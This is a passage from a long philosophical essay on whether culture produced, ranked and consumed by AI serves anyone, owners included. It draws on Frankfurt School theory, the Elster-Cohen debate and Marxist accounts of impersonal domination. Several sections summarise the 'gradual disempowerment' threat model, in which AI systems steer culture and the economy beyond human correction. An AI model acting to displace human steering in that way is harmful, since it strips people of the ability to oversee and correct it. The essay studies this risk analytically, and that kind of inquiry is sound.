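# Whether culture shaped by AI serves any human beneficiary

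## What it means for a culture to serve someone

The Frankfurt School, a circle of German social theorists who wrote about film, radio and popular music from the 1930s on, held that commercial culture serves capital and the people in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI systems make, choose and pass on culture, it could drift away from every human's interests, including those of the people who own the systems.

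Culture here means beliefs, values, practices, art and media. Kulveit and colleagues use the word just as broadly, because their argument ranges from pop songs to ideologies and romantic partners. They also borrow the term "cultural variant" from the study of cultural evolution. A variant is one idea, style, practice or persona that competes with others to be copied, such as a soup recipe, a conspiracy theory or a chatbot's manner of speaking. Variants compete only in the sense that people have limited time and memory, so some spread and others die out. A recipe may spread because it feeds people well, but other variants spread by exploiting a psychological weakness or because someone forces people to take part. Popularity alone is therefore poor evidence that a variant benefits anyone.

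Owners are the people who hold the firms, platforms, models and computing power that produce and spread culture. They include a founder with most of the votes and, in a small way, a retired teacher whose pension fund holds a few shares. People who make claims about "the owners" usually mean someone like the founder, and their claims may not be true of the teacher.

### Control, profit and interests

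People who ask whom a culture serves may be asking who controls it, who profits from it, or whose interests it advances. A controller is someone who can change what the culture produces. A beneficiary is someone whose interests the culture serves better than a stated alternative would. Profit is money, and it can go to people who are neither controllers nor beneficiaries.

The people who control a publication, profit from it and benefit from it can be different, as a hypothetical tabloid shows. Its proprietor, who made his fortune in property, loses ten million pounds a year on the paper but keeps it because owning it gets ministers to return his calls. He controls the paper by hiring the editor, who knows which stories to leave out. The bookmakers who advertise in it and a well-paid columnist profit from it, but he doesn't. It is harder to say whose interests the paper serves. Presumably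 it serves the proprietor's if the goodwill of ministers gets him the planning rules he wants. But if the paper campaigns for years against a new railway line and wins, and his land along the route loses half its value as a result, his own campaign has left him worse off even though he controlled the paper throughout. Meanwhile, a reader who owns no shares and has no say in the paper enjoys reading it for half an hour every morning.

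People can profit from something that doesn't serve their interests, which is easy to overlook because money is so useful. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) points out that wealth is valuable only as a means to something else, while wellbeing is what ultimately makes a life go well. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, reported net income of $15.8 billion for three months of 2026 (*Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, 2026). That figure is good evidence about who profits from a large part of today's media, but no income statement could show whether Meta's shareholders are better off living in the culture their company helps to make.

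### What counts as a person's interests

The simplest account is that a person's interests lie in getting what she wants. Economists came to favour it because choices reveal wants, whereas pleasure and pain are hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues start from a similar account. They define the "alignment" of a social system as how far it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. On this account, the tabloid serves its reader if she wants it and gets it.

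Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* collects several cases that challenge this view. In one, from Derek Parfit, a free, plentiful drug gives you a strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, but missing a dose causes suffering. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, starting the drug improves your life, because you then satisfy an extra desire every morning. Few people would accept that. Someone who opens an app forty times a day out of habit, without enjoying it, is in a similar position, so clicks and hours may be poor measures of benefit.

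One fix is to give more weight to desires about one's life as a whole. Someone who would prefer not to be an addict then has a reason to refuse the drug. This fix does not help with the orphan monk, who has trained in a monastery since early childhood. Offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. His choice is sincere and concerns his whole life, but he may still be missing a better one.

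So a second account defines serving a person as giving her what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. People who stream music, for example, may not know whether their playlists include AI-generated tracks. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer. Of the respondents who use music streaming, 74% thought their playlists held no fully AI-generated music. Yet among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such track. The two figures come from different groups, but if the groups were alike, at least 31 in every 100 listeners would be wrong about their own playlists.

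Some of those listeners would not care, but 41% of streaming users in the poll said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. One of them might play a song every day and stop when she learns that AI made it. The song serves her if we judge by how often she plays it, but it may not if we judge by what she would choose knowing the facts. Learning that a song is AI-generated might also lead other people to try it, since 61% said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, out of curiosity.

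A third account holds that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Philosophers call this an objective list theory, and the list usually includes knowledge and friendship. It differs from the informed-wants account in a case that John Rawls made famous. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, who knows all her options, wants above everything to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. The informed-wants account implies that this is the best life for her, but a defender of the list will think she is wasting her life. Critics find the list élitist because it can imply that something benefits people who neither enjoy it nor want it. In response, some defenders count the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

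Hedonism, an older view, holds that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. The standard test of it is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you value most for the rest of your life, without your knowing you were attached. Many people would refuse. The thought experiment is closer to ordinary life now that people can spend their evenings with artificial characters. A hedonist has to count a lifetime of convincing, enjoyable illusion as a gain, while someone who cares about real friendship, or about whether desires really come true, need not.

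Whether a culture benefits someone can therefore depend on what we count as a benefit, even when the facts about the culture stay the same. Suppose the tabloid's health page frightens a reader out of getting a vaccine. If serving her means giving her what she wants or enjoys, the paper has served her, at least until she falls ill. If it means giving her what she would want if she were informed, the page has failed her, because she would have wanted the vaccine had she known the story was false. And if knowledge is itself one of the things that are good for her, the page harmed her as soon as she believed it. Culture also helps form the wants by which people judge it. Kulveit and colleagues raise this difficulty and respond by looking at how well people fare instead of what they want.

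### Compared with what

Whether something benefits a person always depends on the alternative. The tabloid may leave its reader better off than she would be with no newspaper, but worse off than she was with the local weekly it drove out of business. Both can be true, and people who argue about the tabloid with different alternatives in mind will not resolve their disagreement. The definition of a beneficiary therefore requires a stated alternative.

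*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that an economy dominated by AI systems might never push people's quality of life below present levels, and would still represent "an enormous loss of human potential". The argument compares that economy first with today and then with a better future that humans could have had. Perhaps nobody would be worse off than today, but everyone, owners included, might be worse off than in that better future.

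### Influence and welfare

Influence is the ability to change what happens, and welfare is how well one's life goes. People with influence tend to use it to protect themselves, so the two often go together, but not always. A small child in a loving home has high welfare and almost no influence. A tabloid owner who sold the paper could lose influence over government ministers and be happier as a result.

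Kulveit and colleagues base the milder of their two scenarios, relative disempowerment, on this gap. People keep their wealth, and culture made for humans may flourish as never before, but humans steer less and less of culture as a whole. The researchers compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider reach but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. The comparison is imperfect because conquest took lives and land from those peoples as well as influence. Kulveit and colleagues concede that relative disempowerment is "not obviously bad in and of itself". The worry is that people who cannot steer a culture also cannot correct it when it starts to hurt them. In the harsher scenario, absolute disempowerment, humans also stop benefiting from the culture around them, and in the economic version they struggle to meet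 basic needs.

Whether losing influence is a loss of welfare in itself depends on the account of interests. An objective list of goods can include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. By that standard, someone whose surroundings leave her no room to form her own views has lost something, however comfortable she is. But autonomy over one's own life is more modest than influence over a whole culture, which very few people have ever had. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, anyone who wants a say and no longer has one is worse off. For a hedonist, the loss matters only if it makes someone feel worse, now or later.

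The difference matters a good deal for owners. An owner's fortune might grow every year while she loses any real control over what her platforms publish. Losing that control harms her if it is part of a good life or if she wanted to keep it, but it may not harm her if only pleasure counts. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and culture and still disagree about whether she has been harmed.

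### How AI enters culture now

AI already takes part in culture in four roles, and they differ in what they let a controller do.

The oldest of these systems is the recommender, which chooses what people see. On Facebook's main feed in the United States, 36.6% of views in the second quarter of 2026 came from recommended posts by sources the viewer had no connection to, down from 39.0% a quarter earlier, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The count leaves out advertisements and everything outside the feed. It probably understates software's role, because algorithms also help decide which posts from friends appear.

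AI also produces cultural works itself. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. These tracks draw only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. Most of this music seems to exist to collect royalties, which Deezer withholds when it detects the fraud. Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Even so, the figures suggest that a large increase in AI-made material does not necessarily change what people hear.

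AI chatbots talk with people one at a time, and nobody else has to see the conversation. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% of whom said they had an AI companion. "Companion" can mean anything from a nightly confidant to an occasional chat partner, so the figure is better evidence of how many young people use AI for companionship than of how much it shapes them.

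The last role, as audience, is the least familiar. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, put automated systems at 57.5% of requests to web content in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). That figure includes all bots, many of them far simpler than a language model, and it counts requests, which are not the same as attention. Instagram is a clearer example. Meta told investors that a language model now processes every public post in Instagram's feed and in Reels, its short-video section, and analyses each one on points from topic to tone. A video posted there for other people therefore has a machine in its audience too, and the machine's analysis can feed into ranking and recommendation and so can affect how many people see the video.

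## The Frankfurt School view that commercial culture serves capital

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German refugees in the United States, worked out the best-known version of this view during the Second World War. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), they argued that films, radio and magazines form a single system that serves capital, meaning wealth invested for profit and, by extension, the people who own it. Adorno later explained in *Culture Industry Reconsidered* (1963) that their drafts had used the phrase "mass culture", which they replaced with "culture industry" because the first phrase suggested that ordinary people had made this culture for themselves. Their colleague Herbert Marcuse, in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), extended the argument from entertainment to cars, kitchens and much else that people buy.

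The idea goes back to Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, who argued in the 1840s that the class that controls material production also controls the production of ideas, so its ideas become the ruling ideas of the age. Printing presses cost money, and writers without money depend on people who have it. Marx and Engels added that the ideas of a ruling class seldom look selfish, because any class that wants power has to present its own interest as everybody's. In their example, the king, the aristocracy and the middle class of a country compete for power and end up sharing it, and people there come to regard the separation of powers as an eternal law.

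Marx and Engels thought that such ideas meant little to workers, who had long since lost any religion they once had. A century later, Adorno and Horkheimer had to explain why workers in the richest countries had not overthrown the ruling class and seemed to believe in the myth of success even more firmly than successful people did.

### Who gains, and how

Adorno and Horkheimer considered media firms weak compared with the steel, oil, electricity and chemical industries. Film studios depended on banks, and the most powerful broadcaster depended on the electrical industry, so neither could risk offending the businesses it relied on. Advertising rates were so high that only established companies, or newcomers backed by banks and industry, could pay them. Lenders and large manufacturers therefore gained profit and protection from competitors. Adorno and Horkheimer also noticed that companies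 kept advertising in wartime when they had no goods to sell, and concluded that the purpose was to keep industrial power visible. The companies may simply have wanted people to remember their brands after the war.

A studio that owes money to a bank has good reason to avoid risks. Adorno and Horkheimer described producers who distrusted any manuscript not backed by a bestseller and made films whose endings the audience could guess from the start. Firms added small differences to sell similar products, such as the number of cylinders in Chrysler and General Motors cars or the number of stars in Warner Brothers and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer films. The differences also sorted customers. Market researchers charted the public by income in red, green and blue areas, and publishers produced magazines at a price for each group. Almost everyone could find something that seemed meant for them, and the firms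 sold more at less risk.

Church windows and folk songs are repetitive too, so repetition alone can't be the problem with commercial culture. Adorno and Horkheimer anticipated this objection and replied that great artists such as Mozart also worked within a style but struggled against it, and that their best work shows the struggle. In the entertainment industry they saw nothing to struggle against, because producers design the subject matter to fit the formula from the start. This is a judgement about artistic quality, and someone could reject it while accepting that formulas save studios money.

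Adorno and Horkheimer extended the argument to workers' free time, calling amusement "the prolongation of work". People seek entertainment to escape mechanised work and recover enough strength to face it again, so their employers get a rested workforce without paying for the entertainment. The entertainment also resembles the work. After repeating the same operations all day in a factory, a worker watches a film that follows a standard sequence and requires no independent thought. Cartoons in which Donald Duck is beaten supposedly teach audiences to accept their own punishment.

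Adorno and Horkheimer offered no evidence for the claim about cartoons, and a beating on screen might just as easily make people laugh and forget it. They were more observant about what audiences got out of the cinema. A housewife could sit in the dark for a few hours with nobody watching her, and unemployed people could keep warm in winter. But these benefits come from the dark, heated room rather than the films. They thought customers would not lose very much if most cinemas and radio stations closed. Compared with their stated alternative, a world with far less commercial entertainment, the audience barely benefits.

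### False needs

Adorno and Horkheimer partly accepted the objection that studios give people what they want. They wrote that the film industry grew before the First World War because it began to follow the box office. But they also wrote that the industry "submits to the vote which it has itself inspired," meaning that it had helped create the wants it was satisfying.

Marcuse turned this thought into a theory of true and false needs. He defined false needs as those that particular social interests impose on a person to repress him, and that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He included most needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying a false need can be very pleasant, and Marcuse called the result "euphoria in unhappiness". He held that only vital needs, for food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

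When a man comes to feel that he needs a new car every three years, the carmaker gains a regular customer, and the man's employer gains a worker who has payments to make and is unlikely to risk his job in a strike. The existing order also gains legitimacy, because the man's car may look much like his manager's. Marcuse thought that when a worker and his boss watch the same television programme and visit the same resorts, people mistake this for the disappearance of classes.

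Marcuse defines a false need as one that comes from outside and perpetuates misery or injustice. The first part of this definition is less convincing, because most needs beyond the biological ones come from outside, as Marcuse himself accepted. A child who learns to love reading because her school pushed books on her has not acquired a false need. The second part does more to distinguish false needs from true ones, and it is easier to check. If the man with the car would be happier with an older one and a shorter working week, his need is making him worse off, wherever it came from.

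It is also unclear who has the right to call a need false. Marcuse answered that only the individuals themselves can decide, but that their answer doesn't count as their own while they are "indoctrinated and manipulated". He rejected letting a tribunal decide for them. His position resembles the view that a person's interests lie in what she would want if she knew the facts, but he also required that she be free of the influences that shaped her wants. Nobody in Marcuse's society met that condition, and presumably he didn't either. He asked how people who have been dominated so effectively could create the conditions of their own freedom, but did not claim to have an answer.

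A second objection is that Marcuse overrated the power of the media. He replied that the conditioning began long before radio and television, so people were already receptive when these arrived. That may be true, but it makes the media less important to the argument. If family, school and work had already formed people's needs, a different owner or kind of programme might change little.

### What happens to dissent

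Adorno and Horkheimer thought that the culture industry hired its critics rather than silencing them. Talent scouts and studio competitions picked up anything spontaneous that came from the public. Once the industry had noted how a newcomer differed, it could sell that difference too. When the director Orson Welles broke the rules of the trade, the industry forgave him, because his departures seemed to confirm that the rules were sound. People who would not fit in kept their lives and property but lost their audience. Adorno and Horkheimer took this description of tyranny from Alexis de Tocqueville, who had written a century earlier. Media firms gained novelty, and people in power gained legitimacy because criticism circulated freely without changing much.

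The claim that commercial culture serves capital is hard to disprove. Its defenders can say that a studio suppresses dissent by rejecting a script about a strike and absorbs dissent by making the film. Testing the claim would require saying in advance what unabsorbed dissent looks like. One possible test is whether people who see the film become more likely to join a union. If they do, the studio has made money from something that harms employers, and its interests conflict with those of other capitalists.

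By 1963 Adorno admitted more openly that research had not conclusively shown that particular products make their audiences less capable of independent thought. He relied on a proverb about steady drops hollowing a stone, and on examples such as newspaper astrology. An astrologer who tells readers to drive carefully does no direct harm, but Adorno thought readers become more foolish by accepting that such advice needs the approval of the stars. He also thought that many people half knew the entertainment was a swindle and wanted it anyway. This is a weaker claim than saying they are deceived, and it fits badly with Marcuse's picture of people who have lost the inner distance they need to criticise.

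### From helping capital to existing because it helps

Even if commercial culture helps capital in all these ways, it may not exist for that reason. The social theorist Jon Elster and the philosopher G. A. Cohen, both sympathetic to Marx, debated this kind of inference, from what something benefits to why it exists, in *Theory and Society* (volume 11, issue 4, 1982). They were discussing Marxism in general, but their dispute applies directly to the Frankfurt School.

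A functional explanation accounts for something by its benefits. For example, giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach food. This explanation is sound because giraffes that could reach more food left more offspring, so natural selection favored long necks. Elster objected that Marxists routinely point to a benefit without showing how it produces what they are explaining. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, notes from a seminar taught by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, Williams (2004) quotes Elster's warning that without knowledge of mechanisms at the individual level, Marxist claims about large structures "are condemned to remain at the level of speculation".

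According to the same notes, Elster also complains that Marxists can easily change the beneficiary. They can explain a government's action by the interest of a single capitalist, the interest of the whole class, or capital's need to look legitimate. Whatever the government does, one of these will fit. The Frankfurt account of culture is equally flexible. It can explain a hit film by the studio's interest, a patriotic film that loses money by the interest of the class, and a film that attacks big business by the system's need to look tolerant.

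Elster later gave an example of a benefit that could be mistaken for a cause. In *Further Thoughts on Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory* (1986), he took up the historian Paul Veyne's argument that subjects in the ancient world accepted their rulers because resignation made a hopeless position easier to bear. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, and it appeared just where it was useful, in very unequal societies. But severe inequality caused both the resignation and the benefit. An observer who knew only that the two appeared together would have wrongly concluded that the subjects were resigned because it helped the rulers.

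Cohen replied that one can know why something exists before knowing how it came about. A person who has never heard of oxygen can be sure that a match lit because someone struck it. Likewise, people who knew nothing of genetics could reasonably conclude that insects develop resistance to pesticides because resistance protects them. If a feature regularly appears when it would be beneficial and not otherwise, its benefits probably help to explain it. In the 1982 reply, Cohen recommended looking for parallel cases, both ones that fit the explanation and ones that don't. He also conceded that Marxists had not yet given good accounts of how their explanations work.

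Cohen was as clear as Elster that a benefit alone proves nothing. *Marxism and Functional Explanation* (1978) imagines ten communities without a religion, all close to collapse. A prophet visits each, and one accepts his teaching because its people like his looks. That community survives and the other nine perish. The survivors needed a religion, but that is not why they have one.

So the two men disagreed mainly about what else an explanation requires. Elster wanted the mechanism, while Cohen would accept a reliable pattern for the time being. Elster granted in 1986 that Cohen's position was hard to fault in principle, but he still objected on practical grounds. Historians often have too few cases to establish a pattern, he argued, and their time is usually better spent looking for a mechanism than collecting more cases. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel rejected Elster's approach altogether,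 arguing that psychology and sociology deal with different facts. But asking how a benefit sustains its cause does not require reducing society to psychology. Market competition, for example, can connect the two whatever the people involved are thinking.

The Frankfurt thesis does poorly by Cohen's standard. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that buildings in authoritarian countries looked much the same as buildings elsewhere, and that even political opposites produced similar art. If some of those countries had little private capital, as the Soviet Union did, then private capital can't explain the similarity. Their remarks about Germany support the thesis better. Before the Nazis came to power, German states and cities protected universities, orchestras and theatres from the market, and Adorno and Horkheimer thought this protection preserved some artistic independence. Cohen asked for this sort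 of comparison, but one country is weak evidence of a pattern.

They wrote that when a studio loses money on a contract with a fading star, the loss is a legitimate expense for the system as a whole. This treats the system as if it could accept a loss for the sake of a later gain. Elster (1984), in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, argued that only intentional actors can take one step backwards in order to take two steps forwards later. A studio can plan a loss this way, but capitalism as a whole can't unless someone is planning for it.

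### What could supply the missing mechanism

Owners may deliberately make commercial culture serve capital. Cohen thought that Marxists were too quick to deny this because they feared sounding like conspiracy theorists. He cited the historian Christopher Hill on the English nobles and gentry who defended the bishops in 1641. Some had no special devotion to the Church of England, but they doubted that they could control the state without it. They could coordinate without a secret meeting because people with similar interests meet in the ordinary course of business and politics. In the film industry, a bank can refuse to lend to a studio that wants to make a film about bank fraud, so intention explains quite well why media firms avoid offending their lenders.

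The profit motive explains less about why culture would serve owners as a class. A studio that turns down a profitable film attacking capitalism bears the whole loss, while every owner in the country shares any gain in social peace. Each studio would therefore prefer that a competitor turn down such films. John Roemer, an economist who shared Elster's approach, observed that a competitive economy has no agent who looks after the needs of capital. Adorno thought that commercial culture destroys the independence of art "with or without the conscious will of those in control", so his argument did not rely on intention. He and Horkheimer also suspected that media companies only appear to be in command.

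Competition between firms can work without any such plan. Cohen described an industry in which some firms grow for poor reasons, such as the prestige of being large. If large firms produce more cheaply, they survive and the small ones fail, even though no manager was trying to lower costs. Elster accepted this kind of explanation for markets. Similarly, a studio that stumbles on a reliable formula is more likely to survive than one that bets on unusual films, which explains much of the sameness that annoyed Adorno and Horkheimer. Competition can also explain why companies hire rebels, since a record company that signs a popular rebel makes money.

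But competition favours whatever is profitable for the firm, which may not be what keeps capitalism stable. A studio profits as much from a hit film about a crooked banker as from an equally successful one about a kind banker. Competition would produce a culture that encourages obedience only if works encouraging it sold better, and we would then need to explain why audiences preferred them. Perhaps people with hard lives like comforting stories. In that case the hardship explains both the stories and their usefulness to employers, just as inequality did in Veyne's example.

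Advertising connects the benefit to its cause more directly. A magazine that puts readers in the mood to shop sells more of its advertisers' goods. The advertisers buy more pages, and the magazine grows while a gloomier competitor shrinks. The extra sales pay for more of the content that produced them, which is the kind of feedback Elster demanded. Adorno and Horkheimer noticed something similar in *Life* and *Fortune*, where they could barely tell the advertisements from the articles. This mechanism could sustain many of Marcuse's false needs, at least the ones that involve buying things. If it does, media funded by advertising should do more to encourage buying than media with similar audiences that are funded by subscriptions or public money.

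Advertising does not explain obedience, though. An advertiser has no particular reason to care whether a reader respects her boss, as long as she has money to spend. Advertising also explains little about a film that earns its money from tickets.

The claim about leisure has the weakest support. Employers benefit when their staff come back rested, but they don't pay studios to provide that rest, and a studio earns as much from a pensioner's ticket as from a factory worker's. Tiring work makes people want easy entertainment and makes their rest valuable to employers. That is enough to explain the facts without supposing that entertainment exists to restore the workforce.

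In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science* (*London Review of Books*, 1983), Elster complained that some radical theorists, such as Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu, managed to show that societies are organised for oppression "even in the absence of identifiable oppressors". The complaint applies to only part of the Frankfurt thesis. The lenders, studios and advertisers are easy to identify, and so is the money they make, but the step from their profits to a loyal and compliant population has no identifiable author or working feedback mechanism.

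### The thesis applied to platforms and AI

Today's largest media companies no longer fit the description of a weak industry that has to appease stronger ones. Meta is highly profitable, and it sells advertising directly rather than through a magazine or radio network. On the Frankfurt account, the owners of such a company profit from both the entertainment and the sale of the audience's attention. They also have less to fear from banks than film studio owners did in the 1940s.

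The feedback between audience and product is also faster. A film producer had to wait for box-office returns, while a recommender can respond this evening to what people watched this morning. In the dispute with Cohen, Elster doubted that anything like natural selection could explain social institutions, because he thought their surroundings change faster than they can adapt. That doubt is less persuasive for a feed that adapts within hours. However, a feed adapts to whatever its owners choose to measure. If they measure viewing time or advertising revenue, it will favour posts that hold attention or sell goods, and those posts may or may not make anyone more obedient.

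The market researchers Adorno and Horkheimer described sorted the whole public into three colours, but a platform can choose posts for each person separately. Two people on the same app might see no posts in common, which seems to contradict the claim that mass culture is all the same. Adorno and Horkheimer would probably have answered that the differences are as shallow as those between a Chrysler and a General Motors car. Settling this would require comparing what the posts say and how they are put together, because a count of distinct posts would show variety even if the differences were shallow.

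AI-generated music raises a different problem for this view, because owners of capital can have opposed interests. Much of the AI-generated music on Deezer seems to be uploaded to collect royalties through fraudulent streams. When the fraud succeeds, the uploader takes royalties that would otherwise go to musicians and record companies, some of them large corporations with expensive catalogues. If listeners came to like the generated tracks, a streaming service might gain from cheaper music while those record companies lost.

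## The view that the economic system rules its owners too

Adorno and Horkheimer's suspicion that media companies only appear to be in command drew on an older idea that nobody controls a capitalist economy, including its owners. Later writers call this impersonal domination, meaning that the requirements of a system, above all competition for profit, determine what owners as well as workers do. This resembles the claim that culture could drift away from every human's interests, but differs from it because people who can't control an economy can still get very rich from it.

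### Marx on the capitalist as capital in person

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx distinguishes two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with it, which is all he wanted the money for. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He starts and ends with money, so the only point of the trade is the extra £10, and he has the same reason to trade with the £110 as he had with the £100. If he spends the money on himself, it stops being capital. To keep it as capital he has to put it back into trade, and the same is true of every larger sum that follows. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits".

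The phrase "automatic subject" comes from this discussion. In the German text, value becomes an *automatisches Subjekt* as it passes from money into goods and back into more money. The older English translation has the milder "automatically active character". Marx's argument requires only that people keep reinvesting, for reasons that have little to do with their personalities, although a reader could easily take his remark that value lays golden eggs to mean that money has a mind.

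Marx calls a capitalist "capital personified" only insofar as his sole motive in business is to gain more wealth. The phrase describes his economic role. A mill owner may dote on his daughter and collect clocks, and still run the mill exactly as that role requires.

Competition forces the mill owner to keep reinvesting his profits. Suppose he decides that he has enough and spends them all. A rival puts her profits into faster looms and sells cloth for less, and after a few years the first owner has no profits left to spend. Marx argues that an owner has to keep extending his capital to preserve it, and that he experiences this pressure as "external coercive laws". This is the kind of mechanism Elster asked for, but its force varies with the competition. A secure monopolist can ignore it for a long time, and so can a tabloid proprietor with a fortune in property.

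Marx did not think that this pressure made owners miserable. The capitalist alone decides how much profit to consume and how much to invest, and Marx describes how that decision changed over the eighteenth century. Early in the century, a Manchester manufacturer who offered his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to disapprove. By the end of it, his successors lived in luxury, partly because visible wealth made it easier to borrow. Marx observed that an owner's spending grows along with his investment. When the economist Nassau Senior proposed replacing the word "capital" with "abstinence", Marx replied sarcastically that humanity required releasing the capitalist from his martyrdom.

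### Adorno and Marcuse on a ruling class that is hard to see

Adorno wrote *Reflections on Class Theory* (English translation 2003) in 1942, while he and Horkheimer were working on the culture industry. He thought nineteenth-century owners had formed a class of supposed equals who competed under common rules. The equality was largely fictional, because success depended on the capital and political connections a firm had when it entered the market. Under monopoly, the largest capitalists came to command the smaller ones much as they commanded workers. The ruling class then "disappears behind the concentration of capital", which has grown so large that it looks like an institution of society as a whole.

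Adorno meant by this that the ruling class still ruled, but people could no longer see it. In the same essay, he writes that the ruling class "rules through the system and ultimately dominates it", and that the system always benefits the rulers, "even when it seems to threaten them". He also compares the history of monopolies to gang warfare. According to CTWG's *Introducing Racket Theory*, an introduction to this side of the Frankfurt School, Adorno and Horkheimer used the concept of the "racket" to connect the constant impersonal domination of capitalism with its changing forms of rule. Citing the 1942 essay for the view that nobody is in charge therefore leaves out half of its argument.

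The word "always" is open to Elster's complaint about Marxists who change the beneficiary to suit the facts. If an owner loses everything in a crash, Adorno could reply that he was never a real ruler, or that the crash strengthened owners in general.

Marcuse came closer to saying that nobody rules. In 1964 he wrote that bosses and owners were "losing their identity as responsible agents" and turning into bureaucrats in a corporate machine. He argued that the people who ran the machinery depended on it more and more, so that master and servant were caught in the same vicious circle. In his example, arms corporations needed military orders to survive and grow, while the military needed the corporations to supply its weapons and to tell it which weapons it needed.

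Yet in a footnote to his remark that domination had become administration, Marcuse denied that hired managers or wider shareholding had changed the essentials. He argued that investors still put in private capital and took the surplus that workers produced. In the main text he wrote that the appearance of neutral administration conceals inequality, a claim that would make no sense if the owners had stopped gaining.

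### Postone and Mau on domination without a dominator

Moishe Postone, who taught at the University of Chicago, put the least weight on the owners in his book *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). Its eighth chapter, *The dialectic of labor and time*, published online as Postone (2009), describes an "abstract domination constituted by labor". In a capitalist society people work mainly to obtain what others have made, so work connects them to one another as well as producing goods. These connections create standards that nobody chose, such as how quickly a weaver has to work for her cloth to sell at the going price. If she falls behind, both she and her employer suffer.

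For Postone, capital is the subject that drives modern history. He wanted people to abolish that position rather than have the working class take it over. Autonomies (2018), in a tribute after his death, quotes his hope that people could then become "the subjects of their own social practices", and says that his analysis puts the commodity and capital before exploitation and class war. A hostile review, *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination*, objects that he claimed to explain the Soviet Union and late twentieth-century capitalism without analysing either in any detail. Soviet managers did not compete for profit as private firms do, so a close comparison might have shown whether the kind of domination he described depends on market competition.

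The philosopher Søren Mau gives the clearest recent account in his book *Mute Compulsion* (2023) and in an article based on it, *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (2021). In the article, Mau notes that most explanations of how capitalism lasts rely on violence or ideology. The culture industry thesis relies on ideology. Mau adds economic power, which rearranges people's surroundings until they have little choice but to comply. A tenant goes to work because she has to pay the rent, whatever she believes about capitalism.

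Mau calls this power impersonal for several reasons. It belongs to the logic of profit-making rather than to a person or group. A worker can leave any one employer but can't do without employers altogether. Nobody can trace a change in market prices to a particular individual. The power also acts on people's surroundings rather than on people directly. In Mau's example, cheaper shipping and fertiliser can gradually tie a farming region to world markets without anyone giving its farmers an order.

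If Mau is right, the Frankfurt School may have relied too heavily on culture as an explanation. A television company could broadcast dramas about greedy bankers every night, and most of the audience would still turn up for work the next morning. That would help explain why owners can safely let dissenting films circulate. Mau himself doesn't go this far, because he thinks capitalism needs violence, ideology and economic power together.

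According to the subtitle of the *Jacobin* magazine interview *Capitalism Makes Everyone Bend to Its Will, Rich and Poor Alike* (Mau, 2023), capital has power over everyone, "including capitalists themselves". This is a fair summary of who has to obey, but it could wrongly suggest that Mau thinks everyone suffers alike. He writes of economic crises that "No one is in control". In his account, crises ruin some owners, but the survivors can expect higher profits because they buy bankrupt firms' equipment cheaply and rising unemployment pushes wages down.

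Mau also criticises Postone and like-minded theorists for playing down class. They treat capitalists' power over workers as a result of the market's power over everyone. Mau replies that the market can have such power only where most people own too little to live on and must therefore work for those who own more. In the closing pages of his article, he asks how society could be organised for everybody instead of "a tiny minority of rich people". He assumes that this minority benefits from the present arrangement.

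### Why it matters that the system needs workers

In Marx's theory, new value comes only from human labour. A machine passes its own cost on to the product and adds no more, so an owner who wants a profit needs living workers. Their wages have to buy enough to raise the next generation and to renew the workers' own "muscles, nerves, bones and brains", a phrase of Marx's quoted in *Simple Reproduction*, a commentary on *Capital*. Mau points out that someone must also cook, clean and look after children without pay. Such an economy would stop if the working class died out, however little anyone in it cared about human welfare.

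Marx joked that if labourers could live on air, nobody could buy them at any price. Employers try to push the cost of labour towards zero, but they cannot reach it because labourers have to eat.

This protection is worth having, but it guarantees very little. Marx reprints a recipe by Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, for a soup of barley, maize and red herring that would feed 64 men for 20¾ pence. The protection also covers workers as a group, not each worker. Around 1800, many English farmers paid their labourers too little to live on and left the parish to make up the difference. The unemployed are useful to employers too, because they make anyone with a job easier to replace, but no employer has a business reason to keep a particular unemployed man alive.

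By 1942, workers in rich countries lived far above this minimum. Adorno acknowledged their shorter hours, better food and housing, and longer lives. He explained the improvement as a handout that rulers paid from monopoly profits to secure their own position. If so, workers' comfort depended on the trouble they could cause as well as on their usefulness at work.

Automation threatens both sources of protection. Marcuse saw part of the problem when he wrote that the political opposition loses power as human labour's share of production shrinks. But he was hopeful about complete automation. He quoted a passage from Marx's notebooks predicting that production for exchange collapses once labour is no longer the great source of wealth. People would then have free time to live as they chose.

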